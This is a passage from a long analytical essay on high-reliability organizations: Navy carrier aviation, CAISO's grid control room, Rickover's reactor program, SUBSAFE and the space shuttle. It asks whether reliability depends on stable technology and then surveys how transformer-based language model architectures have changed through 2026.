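According to Rochlin and colleagues, the Navy's carrier crews eagerly sought new technology that would clearly improve both reliability and effectiveness, but resisted novelty for its own sake. They kept to proven methods until some unit had demonstrated and documented a better one in the field. Operators of sophisticated radar therefore still recorded data with grease pencils, and crews set and checked the arresting-cable indicators by hand. The researchers admit that useful caution is hard to separate from mere tradition, but in either case the organization itself slowed the change.

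Schulman describes the same effort in more general terms. HROs limit variation in their inputs, such as resources and demand for their service. They then use detailed procedures and advance modeling to limit variation in how they work, so their service varies little in quality and safety. But they depend on outsiders to make this possible. Public dread of a nuclear accident or a mid-air collision forces managers to concentrate on preventing one, and it brings HROs money, political support and strong regulation. Many HROs can also suspend service, with the regulator's backing, when conditions become unsafe. A company whose customers would immediately switch to a rival if it suspended service can't achieve this kind of stability by effort alone.

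Leveson and colleagues report that air traffic control kept the same technology only because attempts to replace it safely had failed. The safety standard itself may have produced this stability, since any replacement had to be about as safe as a mature system from its first day in service, and new systems rarely are. If so, slow change is partly a result of high reliability, and its presence in HROs does not prove that they needed it.

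Cause and effect may also run in both directions. People who know a system well can judge which changes would endanger it, and by rejecting those changes they preserve the system they know. The observation that reliable organizations have stable technology fits all of these accounts, so cases in which something changed are more informative, provided that one separates changes in staff, working conditions, and the core technology.

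### Changing staff on the carriers

The Navy kept landing aircraft safely despite the constant turnover of its carrier crews. Rochlin and colleagues call the carrier a self-designing organization, meaning roughly that its members create and keep revising its structure and routines while running it, without a designer's overall plan. The existing arrangement developed gradually as crews gained experience, and they wrote so little of it down that it can be learned reliably only from a working ship.

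Besides the long-serving chiefs, many officers and some of the crew have served on other carriers, though in other jobs. Because the Navy replaces people continually, newcomers normally join others who already know the ship. A typical lieutenant commander is mastering his own job, training his juniors and learning about his next post all at once. The researchers think that coping with turnover has benefits, including procedures that are often unusually robust. But turnover also means that the Navy often loses individual improvements before anyone can consolidate them.

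This turnover takes place within a fixed framework. Ranks, regulations and specialized language are the same throughout the fleet, and the small tasks are more or less the same too. During a landing, experienced crew members barely listen to the constant talk on the ship's communication channels, but they notice departures from the expected routine and react almost instantly. They could not do this if the routine were new to everyone. The turnover is therefore evidence about changing staff, not about changing tasks.

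Carriers worked much less well when this continuity broke. The first crew of a new Nimitz-class ship could not arrange aircraft effectively on its deck. The scale model used for planning stood at right angles to the real deck and blocked the responsible officer's view from his only window. When the Soviet navy was fitting out a large nuclear carrier, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that the navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and would lose lives in the process unless it was remarkably lucky. They also thought the Soviet navy was too rigid and too weak in on-the-job training, so inexperience was only part of their reasoning. Other navies had operated carriers for decades by then, but an established technology can still be new to the organization that has to run it, and this newness worried the researchers.

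Dulac and colleagues dispute the claim that the sites faced constant change. They argue that the kinds of change on a carrier are very limited, and that its risk comes mainly from the difficulty of the task and the behavior of individual operators. Much of the space shuttle's risk, by contrast, came from uncertainty about the engineering. If they are right, the instability that the Berkeley researchers saw on the carriers lay mostly outside the equipment.

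### Steady attention and varying action

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) argue in *Organizing for High Reliability* that reliability depends on people paying attention in a consistent way, even as their actions vary. They reject the common view that reliability means repeating the same actions in the same way, because fixed routines cannot deal with situations nobody foresaw. People in reliable organizations keep looking for small failures, questioning their picture of the situation, and correcting it as they go. On this account, people have to achieve reliability again each day, and new technology is one more source of surprises for them to notice.

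This makes the stability condition look much weaker, and the researchers drew that conclusion for other kinds of organization. In an interview with AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, Sutcliffe recalled that the work began with the idea that high reliability probably applied more widely than people had supposed. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe later urged ordinary businesses to operate "mindfully" too.

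The evidence for this argument comes largely from the same literature on the same kinds of sites. It supports the claim that people in successful HROs pay attention in this way, and perhaps that doing so helps them. It cannot show that attention would be enough where equipment changes every few months, because hardly any of the organizations studied faced such frequent change.

Attention also depends on a sense of what is normal, which people partly lose when the equipment changes. Schulman argues that people in an HRO can readily tell whether an action was wrong, because they agree on what correct operation is and understand the system well enough to trace the effects of their actions. Most other organizations work with unsettled technologies and conflicting objectives, and often cannot say what counts as a mistake until much later, if ever. They could not resolve this by paying closer attention.

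Attention is also hard to sustain. According to *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the principles by the Finnish transport agency Traficom, high-reliability organizations face a daily "struggle for alertness", and their staff find it difficult to keep assuming that each day will be a bad one. Boredom and a steady flow of harmless surprises may each make this harder.

### Changing conditions on the California grid

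The best example of reliability under volatile conditions is the control room of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. After California restructured its electricity industry, CAISO had to match supply to demand from moment to moment without direct control over the companies that generated the power. Schulman and the policy analyst Emery Roe began studying its controllers in 2001, during the state's electricity crisis. The controllers kept power flowing for most of that year, though they had to order rolling blackouts on several days.

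Schulman (2015), in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, contrasts this control room with the classic HRO. A classic HRO deals with standardized inputs and repetitive problems, has formal knowledge of how the system behaves, and analyzes before it acts. CAISO's controllers faced widely varying inputs and many kinds of problems. They relied on experience and improvisation, and varied their methods a great deal to keep the output steady. Schulman concludes that high reliability consists of fluctuation within bounds and does not require everything to stay the same.

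Roe and Schulman sort the controllers' work into four performance modes by how unpredictably supply and demand move and how many ways the controllers can respond.

| | Many ways to respond | Few ways to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady conditions** | Just in case: controllers hold ample reserves that they may never need | Just this way: controllers impose emergency measures, such as cuts in demand, to steady the system |
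| **Volatile conditions** | Just in time: controllers assemble whatever combination of resources will balance the grid at that moment | Just for now: controllers make temporary fixes and try to leave this mode quickly |

A controller with ample reserves on a mild day can follow standard procedure, but when a large plant fails on a hot afternoon, the same controller may have to improvise a fix that will last only minutes. Controllers keep the electricity supply dependable by moving between four operating modes, and no single procedure would work in all of them.

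The physics of the grid and its control variables, however, stay the same in every mode. Control variables are Schulman's term for the things an operator can adjust to change the state of the system. On a grid, they include generator output, the routes power takes, voltage, and frequency. When controllers improvise, they recombine actions whose effects they already understand.

HROs also try to avoid conditions that nobody has analyzed. Schulman reports that when grid or air traffic controllers openly state that they are in "unstudied conditions", or nuclear plant staff say they are operating "outside of analysis", the statement can be enough to halt operations, for example by closing a sector of airspace or shutting down a reactor. The staff do not first have to show that an accident is likely. HROs also watch for what he calls precursor conditions, which could lead people into serious errors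 if uncorrected. Some are physical, such as high temperatures or the loss of backup equipment, and others are organizational, such as a noisy control room, overloaded operators or a loss of trust between departments.

The controllers tolerate a great deal of variation inside their operating envelope and very little outside it. This rule is harder to apply on a grid than in a nuclear plant. Shutting down a reactor usually prevents the accident its operators fear, but cutting off the electricity supply causes a blackout, one of the failures the grid organization exists to prevent. Grid operators therefore have to recognize unstudied conditions while they can still return to familiar ones. That depends on someone having studied most of the conditions the system normally meets, which takes time when the system is new.

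### A changing core technology

HRO researchers have said much less about changes in the core technology, and most of it is discouraging. Schulman states that HROs "operate mature, well-understood technologies" and are not research and development organizations. HROs build up long experience by providing the same service repeatedly. A research organization can fail many times and still count as a success if it succeeds in the end, but an HRO's success lasts only until its first failure.

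Schulman's contrasting example is the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities had to act while scientists were still discovering how the virus spread and how to treat it. They had few effective means of control, and there was no agreement on how many deaths would count as failure, so it was unclear what reliable management would mean. This limit deserves some weight because it comes from a researcher who made his career in the field and wants its ideas to succeed. But it is still a generalization about where HROs have been found, and it has the same weakness as the original choice of sites.

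Rochlin (1989) raised a similar concern much earlier in *The Case for Experiential Knowledge*. He attributes the high accident rate of early aviation to a lack of experience with the machines, and notes that the public expected little of them. In modern plants, he fears, many small improvements may arrive so quickly that together they change the nature of the work, and experienced staff can no longer keep up. Managers may then install automated safety systems to make up for the missing experience, and assess those systems on theory alone because nobody has experience with them either.

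The same paper describes a colleague who fitted his house with a solar heating system that was advanced for its time. He could find no contractor with relevant experience. Plumbers burned their hands on collector tubes left in the sun, and a missing valve turned two banks of collectors into an oscillator. But Rochlin observes that as industrial plants became more complex, people who had lived through several changes and understood them became more valuable. An organization may therefore be able to get better at handling change, even if each new system makes part of its old knowledge obsolete.

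The most direct evidence comes from CAISO, because the control room that had coped with volatile markets later had to cope with new software. Schulman recounts that in 2004 it adopted a program meant to reduce the controllers' need to intervene. Every five minutes, the program searched for the cheapest way to balance supply and demand and sent instructions to power plants. At first it made obvious mistakes, such as dispatching 5 million megawatts, roughly a hundred times the state's peak demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and the controllers could no longer understand the logic of some instructions. They learned to enter skewed demand forecasts to get the instructions they wanted, and the engineers then used these workarounds to tune the program.

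The larger system that followed automated a day-ahead electricity market with 3,000 pricing points and continuously estimated the state of the whole grid. One controller complained that it squeezed every megawatt out of the system, so that "we have nothing left to help out without cutting into our reserves". Project managers had promised that the control room would meet the challenge. Another controller agreed that it had, but said the effort went on too long and took far too much attention. Schulman warns that transitions like this can push controllers into precursor conditions and divert their attention from the grid to the details of the new software. His evidence is largely what controllers told him, so it shows strain better than it shows any loss of reliability.

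It is also unclear whether new technology was bound to cause this much strain. CAISO introduced the larger system all at once, so it could not return to the old one if things went badly. The optimizing software reduced the slack that had absorbed mistakes. Schulman raises the possibility of assessing safety when a design is 30, 60 and 90 percent complete, and of slowing some automated actions to the speed of human judgment. If such measures would have helped, part of the trouble came from how CAISO made the change, and a slower, reversible introduction might have spared the controllers much of it.

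## Three hazardous technologies operated while they were changing

CAISO's controllers got new software, but the grid they operated stayed the same. A stricter test needs organizations whose hazardous equipment was new. US naval aviation began replacing propeller aircraft with jets in the late 1940s. In the 1950s the Navy's reactor program sent a series of first-of-a-kind nuclear plants to sea. NASA flew the space shuttle from 1981 to 2011 and treated it as a finished vehicle long before its engineers understood it well enough to justify that. If the strict stability condition holds, none of the three can have been highly reliable until its technology stabilized.

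### Jets on aircraft carriers

The Navy put its first jet fighter into service in 1947. According to *The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010), nobody knew then that a fast jet needs ejection seats, backup hydraulic systems, or powered controls with artificial resistance. Designers learned this by trial and error, and each new model corrected faults that pilots had found in earlier ones.

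Naval leaders felt they could not wait, because they expected the Soviet Union to build jet bombers and the new US Air Force was arguing that long-range bombers had made carriers irrelevant. The Navy ordered designs from several manufacturers, hoping at least one would work, and started series production of some models before finishing flight tests. Twenty-two new Navy fighters made their first flights between 1945 and 1959, compared with five in the following 46 years.

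The jets also upset routines that crews had built around slower aircraft. They burned fuel so quickly that a delay in landing could become an emergency. During the Korean War, a carrier staff tried to move 64 jets from a departing carrier to an arriving one in heavy seas, with bad weather at the airfields ashore. The jets ran short of fuel, and pilots broke up many of them trying to get aboard. A staff officer remembered the admiral putting his head on his hands and shaking.

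In 1954 the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft, more than two a day, and 535 crew members. Between 1949 and 1988 they lost almost 12,000 aircraft and over 8,500 crew. Rubel gives the example of the F-8 Crusader, a supersonic fighter. Vought built 1,261 of them, and 1,106 were in mishaps. He concludes that 88 percent ended as wrecks, which is probably an overestimate, since mechanics can repair some aircraft after a mishap.

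| Period | Major mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|
| 1954 | well above 50 |
| Mid-1955 | 38 |
| 1980–2000 | 2.55 on average |
| Ten years to 2014 | 1.10 on average |
| Fiscal 2014 | 1.69 |

The figures from 1980 onward come from Navy Times' *navy safety boss grapples with 14 spike in aviation mishaps* (2015) and cover Class A mishaps, the most serious category. The Navy has changed its definitions, so the twentyfold fall between 1954 and the 1980–2000 average is approximate.

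New technology was only part of the problem. Rubel says the accident rate from the start of naval aviation to the Second World War, when all the aircraft had propellers and most were simple, was hardly lower than in the early jet years. Some of the worst losses of the 1950s also did not involve jets. In the Pritzker Military Museum and Library's *Vice Admiral Robert Dunn transcript*, Dunn, a former commander of the Naval Safety Center, describes a propeller-driven transport that flew into trees in Florida in 1953, killing 45 of the 48 people aboard. He also recalls an anti-submarine squadron that lost all 22 of its aircraft in one six-month cruise.

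Pilots were used to teaching themselves. A pilot new to an aircraft would read the handbook, show that he could find the controls blindfolded, and take off. Procedures changed whenever a squadron got a new commander or operations officer. One squadron's maintenance depended heavily on a notebook that a chief petty officer kept in his back pocket.

This had been tolerable while propeller aircraft flew much like one another, but in jets some of the pilots' old experience became dangerous. During a later change from propeller to jet aircraft, Rubel observed that the most senior pilots tended to have the most difficulty, and that several quit, crashed or failed their flight checks.

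### What brought the mishap rate down

Some of the remedies were new technology. On a straight flight deck, an aircraft that missed the arresting cables ran into a barrier or the aircraft parked ahead. The angled deck, a British invention, points the landing strip off to one side, so a pilot who misses the cables can take off and try again. According to HistoryCentral, pilots tried a simulated angled deck aboard the Midway in May 1952. Pilots began testing the Navy's first real one on the Antietam in January 1953.

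Steam catapults, which could launch heavier aircraft, followed on the Hancock in June 1954. A U.S. Navy chronology lists 254 launches with seven models of aircraft in the early tests. In August 1955 a Navy pilot made the Navy's first landing with a mirror aid. The mirror reflected a light along the correct path of descent, so the pilot could see whether he was too high or too low without waiting for signals from an officer holding paddles. The official history *United States Naval Aviation 1910–1995* calls the angled deck and steam catapult together the greatest advance in carrier operating capability since the Second World War.

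The angled deck is a problem for the stability condition. Pilots had always been able to break off an approach before touching down, but the new deck also let them take off again safely if they touched down and missed the arresting wires. Some of the carriers' later tolerance for error therefore came from technical change, and a Navy that had frozen its equipment in 1950 would have kept the more dangerous straight deck.

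The other remedies were organizational. In 1953 Captain James Flatley, the new head of the Navy's small safety office, sent his superiors a 64-page report highly critical of aviation safety. The Navy then trained squadron safety officers, improved its accident investigations and published a magazine about accidents and near misses. Pilots could also report their own close calls anonymously, and they had submitted more than 400 such reports by September 1955.

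The change that Dunn ranks second only to the safety center was the creation of replacement air groups, which taught every pilot the same way to fly a given aircraft. The Navy set them up in response to an admiral who asked why pilots on the east coast landed the A-4 Skyhawk with its speed brakes in, while those on the west coast landed it with them out. A newcomer completed an instrument course, classroom instruction and simulator training before a carefully planned first flight. The groups also concentrated each type of aircraft at one station, along with its mechanics and spare parts. In 1961 the Navy added a program of standard operating manuals for each aircraft.

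Many pilots disliked this. Some feared that standard procedures would make them less able to improvise in combat, and Rubel adds that the new methods devalued skills pilots had long associated with being a good aviator. The new methods still brought quick results. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) reports that the Navy cut its major-mishap rate by more than half between 1958 and 1963, while operating some of the most challenging new aircraft in its history. This is good evidence that an organization can become much safer before its technology settles.

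Naval aviation was still far from highly reliable. Half of the 1955 rate would be about 19 mishaps per 100,000 hours, more than seven times the average for 1980–2000. Rubel dates the end of the transition to the late 1980s, when the Navy's rate came down to the Air Force's. By then the Navy was introducing far fewer types of aircraft. In his Pritzker Military Museum and Library talk, Dunn showed that 28 naval aircraft made their first flights in the 1950s and that safety improved as this number fell in later decades. He counts the slowdown as one of the causes. The history therefore supports a weak version of the stability condition, though engines, simulators and maintenance also improved over the same decades, and nobody has separated their effects. The final improvement also coincided with the introduction of a new aircraft, the F/A-18, whose design solved many of the earlier jets' problems.

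Some of this progress depended on accidents. Designers could hardly have predicted every fault of an early jet from theory, and they learned from the failures. But the Navy could have learned much of the rest with fewer crashes. The Air Force, also facing more mishaps, had created a flight safety directorate with 525 people when the Navy's equivalent had 25. After the two services' quarrels of the late 1940s, naval aviators were reluctant to copy anything the Air Force did. Writing a common checklist did not require a crash either. Dunn recalls that once the replacement groups were working, aviators wondered why they had not done this before. The crashes contributed to these reforms mainly by creating pressure to change, and an organization that acted without waiting for that pressure could presumably have saved many lives.

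### Rickover's reactors

The Navy's nuclear propulsion program used a technology at least as new as the jet, but it could not learn in the same way, because a single serious reactor accident in a harbor might have ended the program. Hyman Rickover, the engineering officer who led it from 1949 to 1982, therefore tried to ensure that failures happened on land and in single components.

His engineers built a full-scale prototype of the first submarine reactor inside a section of hull in the Idaho desert. It began a sustained chain reaction in March 1953, and that summer the staff ran it for as long as an Atlantic crossing would take. Crews then trained on it, so when the submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, the people running its plant had already run one like it.

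Conservative design allowed for what the engineers did not know. Rickover preferred to cool reactors with pressurized water, partly because engineers had long experience with water and steam. In such a reactor, a rise in temperature makes the water less dense, which slows the chain reaction, so the plant tends to correct a surge in power without action by the crew. Engineers also used thick shielding and generous allowances for material defects and operator error, which added weight and expense and reduced speed.

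Rickover also tried cooling a reactor with liquid sodium, which was expected to improve performance. The submarine Seawolf entered service with this design in 1957. Its steam system leaked, and because sodium reacts violently with water, repairs were slow and difficult. After less than two years, Rickover had the plant replaced with a pressurized-water one, and he did not let sodium cooling spread through the fleet.

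Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then responsible for reactors, so one office could approve the design, supervise the manufacturers, choose and train the officers, and set the operating procedures. His representatives at the shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him, so a yard manager who was behind schedule could not quietly relax a requirement. Ships' captains could not modify the plant on their own authority. New operators usually spent about six months in a classroom and another six at a working prototype, and outside examiners later tested the crews at sea.

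Novelty alone did not determine how safely reactors operated. In January 1961 SL-1, an experimental Army reactor in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators when one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. That July the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant at sea. It had no backup cooling system, and eight of the men who improvised one died of radiation exposure within weeks. Rickover's program reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years of operation. The organizations differed in their designs, resources and deadlines, so this is not a clean comparison of management methods, but the age of the technology does not easily explain the difference.

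By the 3/n rule, the full record puts the accident rate below about 4 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but most of that experience came after the years of fastest change. Counting ships from their commissioning dates gives only about a hundred reactor-years by the end of 1962, which supports a bound of no better than 3 in 100. The clean early record is encouraging but too short to show high reliability on its own, so the belief that the early plants were very safe has to rest mainly on their design and testing.

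The period of rapid change was also brief. By 1961 the program had produced, besides Nautilus and Seawolf, a submarine with two reactors and an aircraft carrier with eight. But from 1959 the Navy fitted one reactor design, the S5W, in nearly a hundred submarines. Each crew worked with one plant, which changed little between overhauls. Rickover's program came closest to combining new technology with high reliability, but it did so by limiting how much was new at once and standardizing when it could.

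### The submarine safety program

The Navy did not apply the same caution to the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. It was the first of a new class that could dive much deeper than earlier submarines. According to the Navy's reconstruction, which some analysts still dispute, a pipe joint failed and sprayed seawater into the engine room. The water short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines.

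During the Thresher's last overhaul, the shipyard examined 145 of her roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent of those below standard. It did not examine the rest before she sailed. The disaster also showed that a safe state for the reactor could endanger the submarine, because shutting down protected the reactor but removed the power she needed to drive herself to the surface. Rickover's office later changed its procedures so that crews could recover propulsion faster.

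The Navy set up a submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, within months. It deliberately covers only the hull and piping that hold back the sea and the systems a crew needs to recover from flooding. For these, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements, tests and materials that somebody else can check. An experienced welder's assurance that a joint is sound does not count. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair has to document the work and restore the certification before the submarine dives again.

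SUBSAFE also divides authority. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority finds acceptable, and a separate safety office checks the evidence. The Navy teaches the loss of the Thresher in regular training, because most people now working on submarines were born after it sank.

By the Navy's count, it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 without full SUBSAFE certification. The raw comparison overstates the program's effect, since most of the earlier losses happened before 1946, to much more primitive boats. Even so, the Navy has introduced several new classes of submarine since 1963 while holding the standard of proof fixed, and it has not lost a certified one.

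### How the shuttle became routine

The space shuttle was nearly the opposite case. NASA settled the basic design in the 1970s and modified it slowly compared with naval jets, but its view of how well it understood the vehicle changed. On 4 July 1982, after only four test flights, President Reagan announced that the shuttle would be fully operational from its next flight. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year, with commercial satellites and eventually civilian passengers aboard, but it flew only nine in 1985, its busiest year before the first accident.

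Calling a vehicle operational affects how people treat surprises. In a test program, engineers expect to find faults and have to explain each one before clearing the vehicle for more demanding conditions. In a transport service, managers schedule flights on the assumption that the vehicle is ready, and anyone who wants to delay a flight has to show that something is wrong. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists the "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental" among the organizational causes of the second accident.

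The shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. On the second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one of these rings, although the designers had expected no erosion. Engineers worked out how much rubber a ring could lose and still seal the joint, and concluded that there was a comfortable margin. In 1982 NASA formally stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, but then waived its requirement for a backup. As more rings came back damaged, engineers treated the damage as an acceptable and fairly predictable feature of flight.

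The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, engineers notice a sign of danger, officially acknowledge it, review the evidence, find the risk acceptable, and fly again. A successful flight seems to confirm their judgment, and the accepted level of damage becomes the baseline for the next review. Vaughan argues that this can happen without anybody breaking a rule. The engineers analyzed the problem and followed the formal review process, but each review began from a slightly lower standard than the one before.

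On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather, because the rubber rings in the booster joints sealed more slowly when cold. They had seen the worst leakage after the coldest previous launch, but they could not prove that a joint would fail, and their managers overruled them. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing its crew of seven.

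By the 3/n rule, the 24 earlier flights showed only that the probability of losing a shuttle was probably below about 12 percent per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA managers put the probability at 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The 24 successes also did not fully apply to the last launch, which took place in colder weather than any before it.

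The pattern recurred with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements allowed no debris that could damage the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. But foam came off on most flights, and technicians repeatedly repaired the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, a large piece from one part of the tank struck a booster. NASA asked for an analysis but kept flying without waiting for the results. During Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank broke open the front edge of the left wing. The orbiter disintegrated on its return 16 days later, again with seven people aboard.

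NASA flew 87 successful missions between the two accidents, which put the bound at about 3 or 4 percent. It eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent team warned in 1999 that NASA was using previous success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 a task force called much of the flight hardware and software obsolete. The shuttle was old but still poorly understood because it flew so seldom and because damage went unexplained when flights succeeded.

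### Whether NASA should have been a high-reliability organization

The Columbia board wanted to look beyond the foam and the people who had misjudged it. NASA's briefings had led it to expect a vigorous safety organization in which any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of a problem. Instead, its investigators found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, and that safety offices were funded by the programs they were supposed to check. Government auditors had reported the funding problem in 1990. A 1996 contract had moved much of the safety work to a private company and eliminated tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections.

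To explain this, the board consulted researchers on high reliability and normal accidents. It wrote that neither theory was "entirely appropriate", but used several traits from them to judge NASA. One was the ability to centralize some decisions and decentralize others. NASA did this well in mission control, but badly when engineers tried to assess the damage to Columbia's wing, because the team assigned to this had a vague mandate and little direct contact with the mission's managers. The board also compared NASA with three organizations that had managed high risks successfully, including Rickover's program and SUBSAFE.

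*Assessing NASA's Safety Culture* (Boin and Schulman, 2008) objects that the board misread and misapplied the research. It argues that NASA's human spaceflight program has never been an HRO and never could be one, and proposes assessing it as a "reliability-seeking" organization, a term close to the one Rochlin had preferred for all such organizations.

The charge of misreading has some basis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board summarized the high-reliability model as the idea that a system will be reliable and safe if each component is highly reliable, but the Berkeley researchers studied how whole crews catch and correct one another's mistakes. NASA had also plainly never been an HRO, since it flew far too seldom to build up the necessary record, with fewer shuttle landings in thirty years than a carrier could handle in two days.

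The claim that NASA could never have become a high-reliability organization (HRO) is stronger, and it depends partly on definitions. Schulman counts only operators of mature, well-understood technology as HROs. If maturity is part of the definition, the stability condition is true by definition, and no case could refute it. The practical question is whether an organization with immature technology can achieve a record similar to an HRO's. NASA probably could not have done so with the shuttle, because every flight exposed the crew to launch and re-entry, and NASA could not reproduce a complete mission on the ground as Rickover had reproduced an Atlantic crossing.

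But this does not excuse the specific failures the board found. An organization whose vehicle is still in development can fund its safety staff independently and find out why foam is coming off before it flies again. It arguably needs to do so more than an HRO does, because it has less operating experience. Boin and Schulman's objection is a persuasive reason not to judge NASA by an HRO's record, but a much weaker reason not to ask it to adopt some of the same practices.

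La Porte, the Berkeley project's cofounder, wrote a chapter in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (Dick and Launius, 2006) on running high-reliability systems "across many operational generations" and on what it takes to keep public credibility. Such a program long outlasts its managers, its contractors and several vehicle designs. In earlier work on hazards such as nuclear waste, La Porte had used the term "institutional constancy" for an organization's ability to keep its commitments after the people who made them have left. SUBSAFE has managed something like this for sixty years, but NASA had trouble doing so even between Challenger and Columbia, when it still flew the same vehicle.

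### When reliability came, and at what price

Naval aviation became much safer during its period of change, but its mishap rate became low only after new aircraft began to arrive more slowly. Rickover's reactors appear to have been safe from the start, although the early record is short and the program soon settled on one main design. The shuttle never became highly reliable, even though its design changed slowly. These cases show that slow change is not enough for high reliability, and that organizations handling equally new equipment can have very different accident records. They do not clearly refute the strict stability condition, because none of the organizations kept introducing radically different equipment for decades while maintaining an excellent and well-measured record.

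How well people understand a technology seems to matter more than how old it is, as was true of written procedures. Rickover's engineers spent years learning how a reactor plant behaved before they sent it to sea. NASA had two decades of flights to learn why foam came off the shuttle's tank, but it mainly got used to the problem.

The size of the failures also affected what each organization could learn. A jet crash usually killed one or a few people and left the fleet flying, so the Navy had hundreds of accidents a year to compare and could tell within a few years whether a reform was working. Few organizations would now accept so many accidents. A lost shuttle killed seven people and stopped flights for more than two years, and NASA had far too few flights to measure an improvement statistically. It could have learned from small failures instead, such as the eroded rings and damaged tiles,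 but these were ambiguous. The same damage could mean that the design had little margin left or that it had plenty, and each safe return encouraged NASA to believe it had plenty.

Rickover deliberately caused small failures by testing components until they broke and by running a complete plant where a fault would not sink a ship. This took money, time and the authority to make others wait. Congress protected him for most of his career, and the Navy had no competitor that could take its customers by putting a nuclear submarine to sea first. NASA, by contrast, had promised frequent, cheap flights to win approval for the shuttle, and every delay made that promise harder to keep.

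## How fast frontier machine learning changes, and what stays the same

Rickover's program coped with new technology partly by limiting how much of it was new at once. To do the same with frontier models, a developer has to know which parts of the system change and how quickly. Only some parts of the field change constantly. The basic neural network design dates from 2017, while customers may use a particular version of a model for only a few months.

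### Nine years of the transformer

The architecture is the part of a model that engineers write. Nearly all frontier language models with publicly described architectures use some form of the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Many earlier language models were recurrent networks, which processed a text one word at a time and kept a fixed-size summary of it, so details from early in a long text tended to get lost.

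A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw information directly from the tokens before it. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, and compares the current token's query q with the key kⱼ of every token j so far. It gives each of those tokens a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in a key and the weights add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

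Attention takes a lot of computation and memory for long texts. Reading n tokens takes on the order of n² comparisons, and while the model writes, it has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Much of the later redesign of attention, which Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) survey in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, has been an attempt to reduce this computation and memory use.

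In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compares GPT-2, from 2019, with two later large models, DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025), and finds all three structurally very similar. Developers had adopted a better way to mark each token's position, let parts of the attention step share keys and values, and replaced one simple mathematical function with a more efficient one, changes that Raschka calls minor refinements.

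Mixtures of experts are a bigger change. Instead of one feed-forward network, a layer contains many, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, about 3 percent. Transformers have used this design since at least 2020. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists GShard, a transformer from that year with more than 600 billion parameters that sent each token to two experts. By 2026 developers of most large models had settled on many small experts, though they still disagreed about whether experts should differ in size or be shared by several layers. Few developers of closed models describe their designs at all, but Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* calls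 that model a mixture-of-experts transformer.

Hybrid attention is newer and changes the transformer's central step. Some layers attend to the whole text, while others attend only to recent tokens or keep a running summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks did. Tan and colleagues classified 58 model releases by their published designs. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of the 27 from 2026. In two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8, three of every four layers use a running summary.

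All eleven of the leading open models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026 kept some layers that look up individual earlier tokens. Developers also change their minds. The Chinese company MiniMax went from a hybrid to full attention, then to a mixture of full and selective attention. Tan and colleagues chose the releases by judgment and relied on what developers publish, so their survey is better evidence for the direction of change than for the exact proportions.

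The clearest departures from the transformer are small models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a 6.8-billion-parameter model from November 2026 in which 29 of 36 layers use a recurrent method called Mamba-3 and the other 7 use attention. Google's DiffusionGemma refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing one token after another, but NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) lists its architecture as a transformer. No developer has publicly documented a frontier model without attention. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important companies, disclose little about their designs, so they could have built one without documenting it publicly.

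Model architecture has changed steadily but has kept its main parts for nine years, so the claim of constant upheaval is mostly wrong about architecture. That stability helps with safe operation less than one might hope. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a page, and an operator who knew it well could infer almost nothing about how a structurally similar 2026 model behaves with access to a company's files.

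### Training methods and behavior

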